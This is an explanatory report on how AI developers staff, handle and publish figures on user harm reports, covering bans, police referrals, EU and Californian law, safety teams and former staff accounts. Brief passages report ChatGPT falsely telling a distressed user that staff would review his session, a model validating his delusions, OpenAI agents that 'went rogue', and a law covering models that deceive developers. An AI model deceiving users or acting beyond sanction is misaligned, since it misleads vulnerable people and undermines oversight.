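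Amazon's AI division, which scans data for training models, filed over 1.1 million reports in 2025. None contained information that police could act on. When people later reviewed the material, Amazon concluded that 99.6% of the reports were false positives and confirmed 4,376 cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

Those reports make up most of the 1.5 million that NCMEC linked to generative AI in 2025. Of the rest, just over 7,000 concerned users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. More than 145,000 concerned people who used AI on existing abuse files without a text prompt, and over 133,000 were too vague for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form.

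New software can also change some counts even when the amount of abuse stays the same. OpenAI estimated that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A published count of flags would fall by almost half, but the count of CyberTipline reports should hardly change if people still check flagged images before OpenAI reports them, as the company described in its EU report for 2024.

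### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Since the second half of 2024, Anthropic has published the number of accounts it bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign for fairer appeals, quotes the figure for July to December 2025 on its site, citing Anthropic's transparency hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
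| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic does not explain why in its hub. The increase does not show that dangerous use rose eightfold, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it does not serve or for breaching its terms of service, and it does not say how many bans fall under each reason. The total also does not reflect how serious each case is, and one person who opens a thousand accounts to send spam could add a thousand bans to it.

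About 4% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in the second half of 2024, 3% in the second half of 2025 and nearly 11% in the first half of 2026. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or its reviewers became readier to admit them. The 42,000 successful appeals are a minimum for wrongful bans, because some people with a good case never appeal. The true number is probably far below the roughly 1.2 million implied by applying the 11% success rate to all 11.4 million bans, since spammers with many accounts have little reason to appeal.

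OpenAI does not give total bans or appeals on its equivalent page.

### Government requests

Governments ask OpenAI for data far more often than they did in 2024. In the second half of that year, OpenAI received 57 requests for account details, 13 for content and one emergency request. The figures rose to 224, 75 and 10 in the second half of 2025, and to 620, 146 and 28 in the first half of 2026.

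In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed some data in response to 65% of requests for account details and 83% of requests for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. It does not explain why it disclosed nothing in the other cases. In the emergencies, police may have failed to show that someone's life was in danger, or OpenAI may have had no data on the person concerned.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities in three months, whereas police had sent it 28 emergency requests in the previous six months, so in urgent cases the company usually makes the first contact.

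National security demands appear only in broad ranges, as US law requires. OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reports between 0 and 99 for 2024, so the actual number could be zero for either company.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online services that carry or find other people's content. Services that host content must let people notify them of illegal material, and most online services must publish a yearly report on moderation. The largest services have further duties. The DSA is hard to apply to chatbots because they generate much of the content themselves.

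The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first such decision for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. The company asks these users to write to it in English. It uses translation tools on messages in other languages and replies in English.

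From January 2027, OpenAI will also have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to search, although many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission agrees, researchers could ask for data on how ChatGPT handles users who are in crisis or who threaten others. Otherwise, the private conversations in which most serious cases arise could stay largely outside the strictest rules.

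Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a private chat with a model counts as hosting. Even where Article 18 applies, the reporting rules do not require a company to count the cases it refers to the police.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish yearly DSA reports. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company received no orders from member states to remove content or provide information under the Act in 2025. It publishes the number of notices and its handling times in spreadsheets, and readers need to know several of its conventions to interpret them:

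- OpenAI files each notice under the category its sender chose, even if staff later find a different breach or none.
- One piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, such as hiding it and closing the account.
- Warnings appear under suspensions of service.
- A handling time of "0 hours" means half an hour or less.

For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median handling time of each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by volume. This can hide long delays. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of 20 hours, another has five with a median of two hours, and a third has two with a median of one hour. The published figure would be two hours, although 1,000 of the 1,007 notices were in the subcategory with a median of 20 hours.

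OpenAI's 2024 report describes which decisions the company automates. Software tracks each account's breaches, sends warnings and can end access after repeated misuse. OpenAI says that the individual breaches behind a ban are "typically" found through manual review, and that a person reviews appeals. Software can also remove customised chatbots from OpenAI's store without a person deciding.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. The report includes web addresses that Anthropic's outside search provider blocked at its direction. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT itself as well as its search function, store and developer forum, so the two companies' totals measure different things.

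In the text of these reports, neither company states how many moderators it has, and Fernández gives no number for xAI. Article 42 of the DSA requires very large online *platforms* to publish how many people moderate content in each EU language. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so on the wording of that article OpenAI may not have to publish a headcount even after January.

### Britain, Canada and California

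The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to offer an easy way to report illegal content and a complaints procedure. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. As passed in 2023, the Act covers chatbots that search the web and services where users share content with each other, but not a chatbot that only answers one person in private. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand yearly transparency reports from services on its register of the largest and riskiest.

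In February 2026, OpenAI voluntarily promised Canada's AI minister that it would set up direct contacts with police. Canadian law did not then require AI developers to tell police about threatening users.

California has two relevant laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. The first, SB 243, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots but could well include a general chatbot that remembers its users. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and publish it. Anthropic's transparency hub links to such a protocol, though Anthropic does not mention the law there.

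From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This will be the first count of self-harm responses that a law requires from chatbot companies in the state. It has the same weakness as the count of police referrals, because the figure will be high for a chatbot that shows a helpline number whenever someone mentions sadness, and it will leave out any suicidal users a chatbot misses.

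The second law, SB 53, concerns the most powerful models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can report incidents to the same office, which must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

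SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or from loss of control over one, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A developer whose chatbot helped one user plan a shooting would not normally have to report it under this law.

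## Teams, job roles, contractors and reporting lines

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish organisation charts, so outsiders have to use job advertisements, a few staff biographies and press reports of reorganisations to work out who handles harm reports. An advertisement proves only that a company wanted someone for a role, and the company may have been filling ten new posts or replacing one person. Job sites also copy advertisements and can leave them up long after a post has closed. Companies also make mistakes in their advertisements. Anthropic's advertisement for an *Enforcement Operations Lead* begins by describing a different job, an analyst who tests models before and after launch, and only the list of duties further down fits the title.

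### OpenAI's operations staff

Urgent cases at OpenAI should go to the Global Safety Response Operations team, whose analysts work rotating shifts that include nights, weekends and holidays. They handle user reports, support tickets and cases that colleagues escalate, and they act as incident managers when a case depends on a difficult reading of policy or law. They also check the quality of decisions across the company's global teams. OpenAI asks candidates for at least five years' experience in trust and safety, moderation, investigations or fraud, and prefers people who have worked on escalations or with law enforcement.

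OpenAI has advertised a similar post in Dublin, *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*. Dublin is usually eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so staff there can take some of California's overnight cases during their working day.

OpenAI has also sought content integrity analysts, again with at least five years' experience. They handle some high-stakes escalations, but much of their work is on the system for ordinary cases. They decide how the usage policies apply to situations the policies don't explicitly cover, and propose policy changes. They also design the processes for user reports, appeals and enforcement, train reviewers, and measure how consistent the reviewers' decisions are. OpenAI values experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so these analysts may encounter some of the dangers that the Preparedness team studies before a launch.

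OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst* job listing offers candidates a choice between large-scale enforcement and "emerging risk operations", which covers new kinds of harm. Reviewers have no written procedure for these harms, so someone has to decide the first few cases and turn those decisions into rules.

Another group, Critical Harm Operations, builds enforcement systems for the most severe risks. Its cyber misuse lead would manage people, personally decide hard cases and turn disagreements between reviewers into clearer rules. An analytics team develops software that sorts and routes cases and monitors the backlog. According to OpenAI's *Analytics & Automation Lead, User Safety & Risk Operations*, the team's manager also helps decide where human judgement must remain central. The post is more important than its title suggests because the sorting software affects which cases a person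 reads first.

OpenAI has called its operations staff Trust & Safety Operations, User Safety & Risk Operations, and Trust, Safety & Risk Operations. These could be successive names for one group or names for overlapping groups, so counting each as a separate team would probably exaggerate the size of the organisation.

### Investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigators belong to a different group, Intelligence & Investigations. The *Abuse Investigator* role is for a specialist in violent attacks and terrorism who reviews leads, disrupts abusive users and responds to urgent cases that existing tools missed. Candidates need at least 12 years of work on violent offenders, extremists or people at high risk. OpenAI suggests backgrounds in policing, threat assessment, psychology and social work. It also wants familiarity with SQL and Python, which investigators use to search large sets of records.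 Investigators take on-call shifts and brief senior leaders, which suggests that executives hear about at least some threats to life.

On 11 March 2026, a job board listed a New York version of OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* (2026) post, focused on violent threats. This was less than two weeks after OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI may have been expanding the team in response to the shooting, but it could equally have been replacing someone or filling a post it had already planned.

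Child safety reviewers are also grouped with the investigators. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* role is based in San Francisco, London, Dublin and Singapore, or remotely in the United States. Specialists examine suspected abuse material and signs of grooming, and prepare CyberTipline reports for legal and operational checks. They work some weekends as part of a five-day week.

| Company and role | Group | Experience requested | Advertised base pay |
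|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, global safety response analyst | User Operations | 5+ years | $189,000–210,000 |
| OpenAI, child safety specialist | Intelligence & Investigations | No number of years | $158,400–220,000 |
| OpenAI, cyber operations lead | User Safety & Risk Operations | 8+ years, 4+ leading teams | $252,000–335,000 |
| OpenAI, abuse investigator | Intelligence & Investigations | 12+ years | $288,000–425,000 |
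| Anthropic, enforcement operations lead | Safeguards | 5+ years | $230,000–270,000 |
| Anthropic, child safety analyst | Safeguards | No number of years | $245,000–285,000 |

OpenAI asks its investigators for more than twice as much experience as its response analysts, and the lowest-paid investigator would earn $78,000 more than the best-paid analyst. These differences make sense if investigators receive only the hardest cases, though an analyst on a night shift may have to recognise that a case is hard before an investigator sees it.

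### Anthropic's Safeguards team

Anthropic puts more of this work in one organisation. Its Safeguards team combines specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

Anthropic's enforcement operations lead oversees the review of content that users report through the company's form, manages outside content moderation firms and supplies enforcement figures to regulators. The advertised duties include replacing manual spreadsheet work with something more reliable, so at least some of Anthropic's regulatory reporting depended on spreadsheets when the advertisement was written. Hand-kept records are a common source of small discrepancies in published totals.

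Anthropic divides its enforcement analysts by type of harm. In July 2026, Inference Jobs' *Safeguards (Trust & Safety) Jobs* listed 29 vacancies, most at Anthropic. They included separate analyst posts for biological harms, chemical and explosive harms, radiological and nuclear harms, child safety, stolen accounts and banned users who return. A specialist can spot a dangerous chemistry question that a generalist would miss. But a case involving several harms, such as a man blackmailing a teenager from a stolen account, could go unhandled unless one analyst takes charge of it.

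Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) describes a job that involves managing queues as much as reviewing cases. The analyst assigns work, monitors deadlines, decides new or ambiguous cases and coordinates reports to NCMEC. Anthropic has also sought an analyst for trafficking, sextortion, bullying and harassment, who would join the user well-being team. The first task was to set up detection, review and escalation for these harms, so Anthropic probably had no complete process devoted to them when it advertised the post.

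Anthropic also expects software engineers in Safeguards to analyse user reports of inappropriate content or accounts and to tell research teams about patterns of abuse. It says machine learning engineers in Safeguards use reports to build detection models.

Jacob Klein leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, whose work includes looking for new ways around the company's defences. He previously built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and worked on countering violent extremism at Google, according to his RSA Conference biography. xAI prefers candidates with experience in social media trust and safety, so chatbot companies are hiring people who learned the work on other kinds of product.

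Anthropic tells applicants for a post dealing with account abuse that staff in its policy and enforcement teams share on-call duty. Unlike staff on a night shift, who would already be reading cases, someone on call may be asleep until an alert arrives. This could affect how quickly the company deals with messages over a weekend. In August 2026, a Claude user wrote a threat on a Friday, and Anthropic reported it to police the following Tuesday. Anthropic has not said whether on-call staff saw it in between.

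### xAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

xAI recruits safety operations staff in Bastrop, Texas. They monitor content, process appeals and check automated decisions, according to a job site's summary of xAI's *Senior Analyst, Safety Operations*. They also train Grok to enforce the company's terms of service. An analyst who overturns a wrongful ban could therefore help correct the model that caused it, without waiting for another department. Training Grok to catch rule-breakers, however, is a different task from training it to refuse their requests.

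For child safety work, xAI prefers people who have worked with child protection organisations and can build classifiers (*Senior Analyst Safety Operations Child Safety*). The company describes its structure as flat and expects all employees to do hands-on work (*Manager, Safety Operations*). A flat structure can shorten the path from reviewer to engineer, but it can leave people unsure who has the authority to close an account or call the police.

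Google, Meta and Microsoft had trust and safety staff long before they had chatbots. These staff may cover YouTube, Instagram or Xbox as well as an AI product, so job titles and company-wide headcounts don't show how many deal with Gemini, Meta AI or Copilot. None of the three companies appears to publish a staffing figure for its chatbot alone.

### Contract reviewers

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use outside firms to review harmful content. OpenAI's *Cyber Operations Lead, Critical Harm Operations* calls such firms "BPO partners", where BPO stands for business process outsourcing. The cyber lead trains and certifies reviewers, monitors their productivity and works with the firms' managers.

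OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Manager*, from autumn 2025, lists "day-to-day vendor escalations" among the urgent risks the manager must address. This implies that contract reviewers read much of the queue and pass harder cases to employees, which is a common arrangement. At Anthropic, the child safety analyst is the main contact for outside review partners and is responsible for their training and quality checks. Some of the people who see the worst material are therefore not employed by the AI developer.

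An employer can use calibration to check the work of reviewers it rarely meets. Several people judge the same cases separately and compare their decisions with agreed answers. If five of 20 contract reviewers dismiss a veiled threat that a senior analyst would escalate, the manager can retrain those five. If 15 dismiss it, the problem is probably the written rule.

Outside firms also work under service-level agreements, which set targets such as the share of cases they must review within a given time. Anthropic's enforcement operations lead sets them, and OpenAI's cyber lead must ensure that reviewers meet them. Both companies therefore have internal deadlines for at least some reviews, though they publish almost none.

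The advertisements do not show whether contractors read the queues for violent threats or suicidal users, which outside firms supply reviewers, or how many they supply.

OpenAI's best-known contract reviewers rate answers for quality. Hundreds of them work on Project Lily, which Cox revealed in September 2026. Internal documents show them teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. The reviewers do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal details first but admits that some get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

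A Project Lily contractor who reads a threat cannot tell who wrote it. To protect anyone, the contractor would have to pass the conversation to an employee who can trace the account. The hundreds of people who read chats for quality therefore do not add to the staff who handle dangerous conversations, although their ratings may make later models less likely to encourage a user's delusions.

In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that Kenyan workers employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm, had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, including descriptions of child abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a safety tool to recognise such text. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months ahead of schedule.

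| Contract work | What people read | What their decisions affect |
|---|---|---|
| Harm review at OpenAI and Anthropic | Flagged or reported content | Action against a user or account |
| Project Lily | Real chats without usernames | How later models answer |
| Labelling in Kenya, 2021–22 | Passages of disturbing text, mostly from the internet | What a classifier detects |

### To whom the teams report

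OpenAI has mostly placed its operations staff in customer support. The content integrity, Dublin and operations manager posts all belong to the Support organisation, and a job board listed OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* (2026) under User Operations in February 2026. This helps because many complaints arrive as support tickets, but support departments also tend to value speed and satisfied customers, which can conflict with closing a customer's account. OpenAI asks its cyber operations lead to have "exceptional customer-service acumen" and to balance safety with a good experience for users.

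OpenAI may have moved the operations staff out of Support. It advertises the cyber and analytics posts under a separate Trust & Safety heading, and the analytics team counts Support among its partners. But OpenAI may only have changed the labels on its careers page.

None of the investigator advertisements names the executive in charge of Intelligence & Investigations. Legal staff appear throughout OpenAI's advertisements as colleagues to consult, not as managers.

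In February 2026 OpenAI was recruiting a head of trust and safety affairs in public policy, reporting to the vice president for global policy. Despite the title, OpenAI's *Head of Trust & Safety Affairs* (2026) lists outreach and communications duties on subjects such as child safety, mental health and elections. These include preparing executives' talking points and planning the company's public response to incidents. That same month the vice president, Ann O'Leary, wrote OpenAI's letter to Canada about the Tumbler Ridge account. So the people who explain a failure to a government may work in a different part of the company from those who reviewed the case.

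Anthropic's recruitment data list "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" as a department with no parent department. This is only weak evidence that the team does not belong to product or research, because companies often arrange recruitment software for convenience. Anthropic also has a Safeguards Research Team, which studies how people get past a model's defences and how to monitor for misuse. Anthropic wrote when it introduced the research team in 2025 that the team would work closely with "Anthropic's broader Safeguards organization".

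### OpenAI's reorganisations

In August 2025 OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped ChatGPT's personality, into the larger post-training group. The researchers began reporting to that group's leader, Max Schwarzer, according to a staff memo that TechCrunch obtained and TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) summarised. Joanne Jang, the team's founding leader, left to start a research group on new ways for people to use AI.

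The move put the researchers who study how ChatGPT should behave in the same part of OpenAI as those who train it. If users report that ChatGPT agrees with their delusions, these researchers probably have to fix the problem. A later OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, still places the renamed Personality & Model Behavior team under post-training. The team wants to learn how individual users would like ChatGPT to behave and tailor models to them. That goal can conflict with safety, because a person in a delusion may most want a chatbot that agrees.

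A bigger change followed in July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. This account comes from *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relied on reporting by Wired and noted that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

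Heidecke's responsibilities included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety Systems also includes the Model Policy team, so after the change both the people who write the model's rules and the people who train it reported to research leaders. If the operations staff stayed in User Operations, the people who read complaints still worked in another part of the company.

Opinions differ on whether safety staff should report to research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives the argument for it, which is that a separate team that arrives at the end of development finds problems after others have made most of the important decisions. The argument against is that an independent team can resist people whose job is to make the model more capable. Both are plausible, and an organisation chart can't show which applies at OpenAI. A record of launches that safety staff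 tried to delay, with the outcome of each attempt, would be better evidence.

In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

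According to The Next Web, nobody disputes that OpenAI has assigned biological and cyber risks to separate senior staff. It is unclear whether they still form a team in any useful sense. OpenAI's statement is consistent with them meeting regularly, sharing tests and giving Jain a single recommendation, but also with them sharing only a manager.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. An earlier leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, took over in July 2024 and stepped down the following year to become an intern at the company, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported. Frequent changes of leader make it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible, but they don't prove that the tests became worse. Around the time of the reported break-up, OpenAI moved some testing of an unreleased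 model, Astra, into more isolated environments because of its cyber abilities, so someone at the company still had the authority to impose precautions.

Other senior people left OpenAI that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August. Joshua Achiam also left. He had led the mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, until OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

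These departures are weak evidence of how harm reports are handled, since none of the people named is known to have run a review queue. Journalists tend to notice when executives and prominent researchers leave, but the public might never hear about analysts resigning, even if many left at once.

### How many people do this work

No public record shows how many people handle harm reports at OpenAI or Anthropic. The traceable figures cover related groups: about 14 researchers in model behaviour, seven people in mission alignment, ten in Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team when it began, and hundreds of contractors on Project Lily. Headcounts for trust and safety teams also circulate, but they have no traceable source, so the true numbers should be treated as unknown.

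The shift pattern allows a rough estimate of the minimum size of one OpenAI team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one response analyst on duty at all times takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or five or six after allowing for holidays and sickness. Keeping two on duty would take about ten people. The minimum is lower if OpenAI covers some nights with on-call staff who are not actively working. The advertisements give no basis for estimating a maximum, and these figures exclude any contract reviewers.

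## What current and former staff describe

Few people who review flagged conversations have spoken publicly, and most of the former OpenAI staff who have spoken did other jobs. Some managed trust and safety or product safety, while others wrote safety reports for new models or studied how the models behave. Former staff who never reviewed chats can still know a lot about a company's priorities, but they are less reliable sources on how long a flagged chat waits for review.

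### People who read the chats

A former OpenAI worker called Sarah, who likened her job to reading people's diaries, appears in a late 2026 investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished. Its summary describes "a tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. According to the headline, the team reads the darkest chats "too late to help".

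The summary gives no figure for the length of the delay or the size of the "tiny" group, which could be five people or fifty. It gives only Sarah's first name, which may not be her real one. A rough calculation still makes the complaint plausible. Suppose ten people each read for six hours a day and spend ten seconds on each message. They would read 21,600 messages a day and take just over nine working weeks to read one million. Unless software had put the urgent messages first, they would reach most people in danger far too late. Nobody can understand a long conversation in ten seconds, either. A group this small depends heavily on its sorting software, so the backlog could reflect poor sorting as well as too few staff.

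OpenAI agrees with the investigation that its team of reviewers is small, but presents this as a protection for users. In a post about its legal fight with The New York Times over chat records, it said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". A smaller team means fewer strangers see what users confide, but flagged chats may wait longer for review.

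In the same post, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt messages so that even the company could not read them. It did not explain how reviewers would then see the rest of a flagged conversation.

*Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents, reports that Microsoft contractors review the prompts and images people give Copilot. The contractors see a large number of requests for sexual AI images, and the headline describes them as horrified. Such work can upset even people who, like the contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily, have no part in protecting the user.

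All four Kenyan workers interviewed for *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) said that labelling text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 had scarred them mentally. They said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows roughly two to four minutes each. Sama, their employer, said the figure was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. The workers said that pressure to produce left little time for counselling, while Sama said they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups.

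These workers were training a classifier before ChatGPT existed, so they were not handling cases of users in danger. Their dispute with Sama is still relevant to review work done by contractors, because OpenAI's advertisement for a cyber operations lead lists monitoring outside reviewers' productivity as a duty. Targets that leave too little time for each case can harm reviewers and make mistakes more likely. Current targets are not public.

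### Former managers and safety staff

Dave Willner headed trust and safety at OpenAI from early 2022 to July 2023, when he moved to an advisory role. In a LinkedIn post about his departure, he wrote that since the launch of ChatGPT, which happened during his tenure, he had found the job increasingly hard to combine with raising young children. His post is evidence that the job had become very demanding, but he does not describe backlogs or disagreements over cases in it.

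Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021. After leaving the company, he examined the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian man who came to believe, over a very long exchange with ChatGPT, that he had made mathematical breakthroughs. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm he had suffered and including excerpts from the conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler considered the replies largely generic or misdirected. Support staff advised Brooks on personalisation settings and did not escalate his case to the trust and safety team.

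ChatGPT had also misled Brooks by assuring him that his distress would automatically trigger an internal flag and that staff would review the session. Adler told Futurism that ChatGPT could not start a human review or detect whether other software had flagged the conversation. A user who believes such an assurance has less reason to complain through a channel that works. Brooks did complain directly to support staff, and the suggestions he received included how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

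When he complained, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. A user report was therefore probably the company's best chance of learning about the case.

Adler's evidence is strong on the replies Brooks received but weaker on what happened inside OpenAI, because Adler no longer worked there and could not check whether a support agent had raised the case with a colleague. If nobody did, the fault probably lies in the first stage of triage. OpenAI has placed much of its trust and safety operation within its support organisation, which ought to make escalation easy, but an agent who treats a message about delusions as a complaint about settings will not escalate it.

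David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major releases. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) repeats passages that TechCrunch quoted from the essay.

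Robinson mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. Companies find such problems after release partly through user reports and automated flags. If reviewers are slow to read them, the same fault can harm more people before anyone corrects it.

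He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that a single human error cannot cause a disaster. For harm reports, this would mean that a dangerous conversation had more than one route to a reviewer. In the earlier invented example, a conversation had to pass two filters in a row, and 85 or 86 of every 100 real threats passed both. If the company added a separate detector, built differently, that found half of the threats the filters missed, about 93 would reach a reviewer. The gain would be smaller if both systems missed the same vaguely worded threats, and someone would have to read the second detector's false alarms.

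Robinson also wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. That criticism applies less well to the people who investigate users, because OpenAI looks for violence investigators with long experience of dangerous people. Robinson may not have met those colleagues, or he may have meant people who design safe systems, which takes different skills from assessing a dangerous person.

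OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". He also listed stronger security in research environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring of models. Neither his reply nor the quoted parts of Robinson's essay cover how many people read harm reports.

Two other OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the company's AI "went rogue", but got no result, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives told them that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two had raised their concerns by email, which is better evidence than a memory of a meeting because hindsight cannot change it. Their account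 is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's statement, although OpenAI may have become more willing to slow down after the incidents.

None of these accounts describes a queue for harm reports at Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or Character.AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", but his warning was not about user reports.

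### Too little time, for different reasons

Several people with different jobs complain of a lack of time. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. Willner found his job harder after ChatGPT's launch, the Kenyan workers complained of quotas, and the team in the Pulitzer Center's summary could not keep up. Together, these accounts are stronger evidence of time pressure at OpenAI and its contractors than one unhappy person's account would be.

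The causes differ, though, and so would the remedies. A launch team works towards a release date, so delaying the release gives it more time. Hiring reviewers would not have given Robinson's colleagues time to think. A review team handles messages from people who already use the product, so postponing the next model would do little to shorten its queue.

A lack of money alone is unlikely to explain a very small review team. Bot Mutiny notes that after the incidents involving its agents, OpenAI began checking 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Over a year, that would pay the salaries of about 900 response analysts at $200,000 each, roughly the middle of the advertised range. The comparison is rough because the check may be temporary and much of its cost may be computing. Still, the spending suggests that OpenAI can find large sums for review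 when executives consider it urgent. It may keep the harm team small because it wants to protect privacy, because suitable people are hard to find, or because it ranks other work higher.

### Why some people speak and others do not

Reviewers have good reasons to keep quiet besides protecting their employer. They know intimate facts about strangers, and telling a journalist a detailed story could expose a user who never harmed anyone. Details such as what a message said and how many days it waited for review would best test a claim of delay, but they are also among the hardest to publish responsibly.

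Anonymity makes it safer for staff to speak, but readers then cannot check when the person worked at the company or what they could see. It also protects members of small teams less well. If only ten people can see the size of a backlog, anyone who gives a journalist the exact figure becomes one of ten suspects. OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder relays. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The Information had a single source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

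Satisfied workers rarely contact reporters, and status also affects who speaks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares OpenAI's 2024 dissenters with Frances Haugen, the Meta whistleblower, and Timnit Gebru, a researcher Google fired. Well-known researchers can attract attention and find other work more easily than a contract reviewer who depends on a reference from an outsourcing firm.

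Descriptions from staff also tend to emerge after something has gone wrong. The public learned only after the shooting that OpenAI staff had debated the Tumbler Ridge account. Such descriptions soon become outdated. Adler led product safety before ChatGPT existed, and Willner left more than two years before OpenAI loosened its test for police referrals, so neither can describe from his time at the company how staff apply the current rules.

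### OpenAI's internal channels

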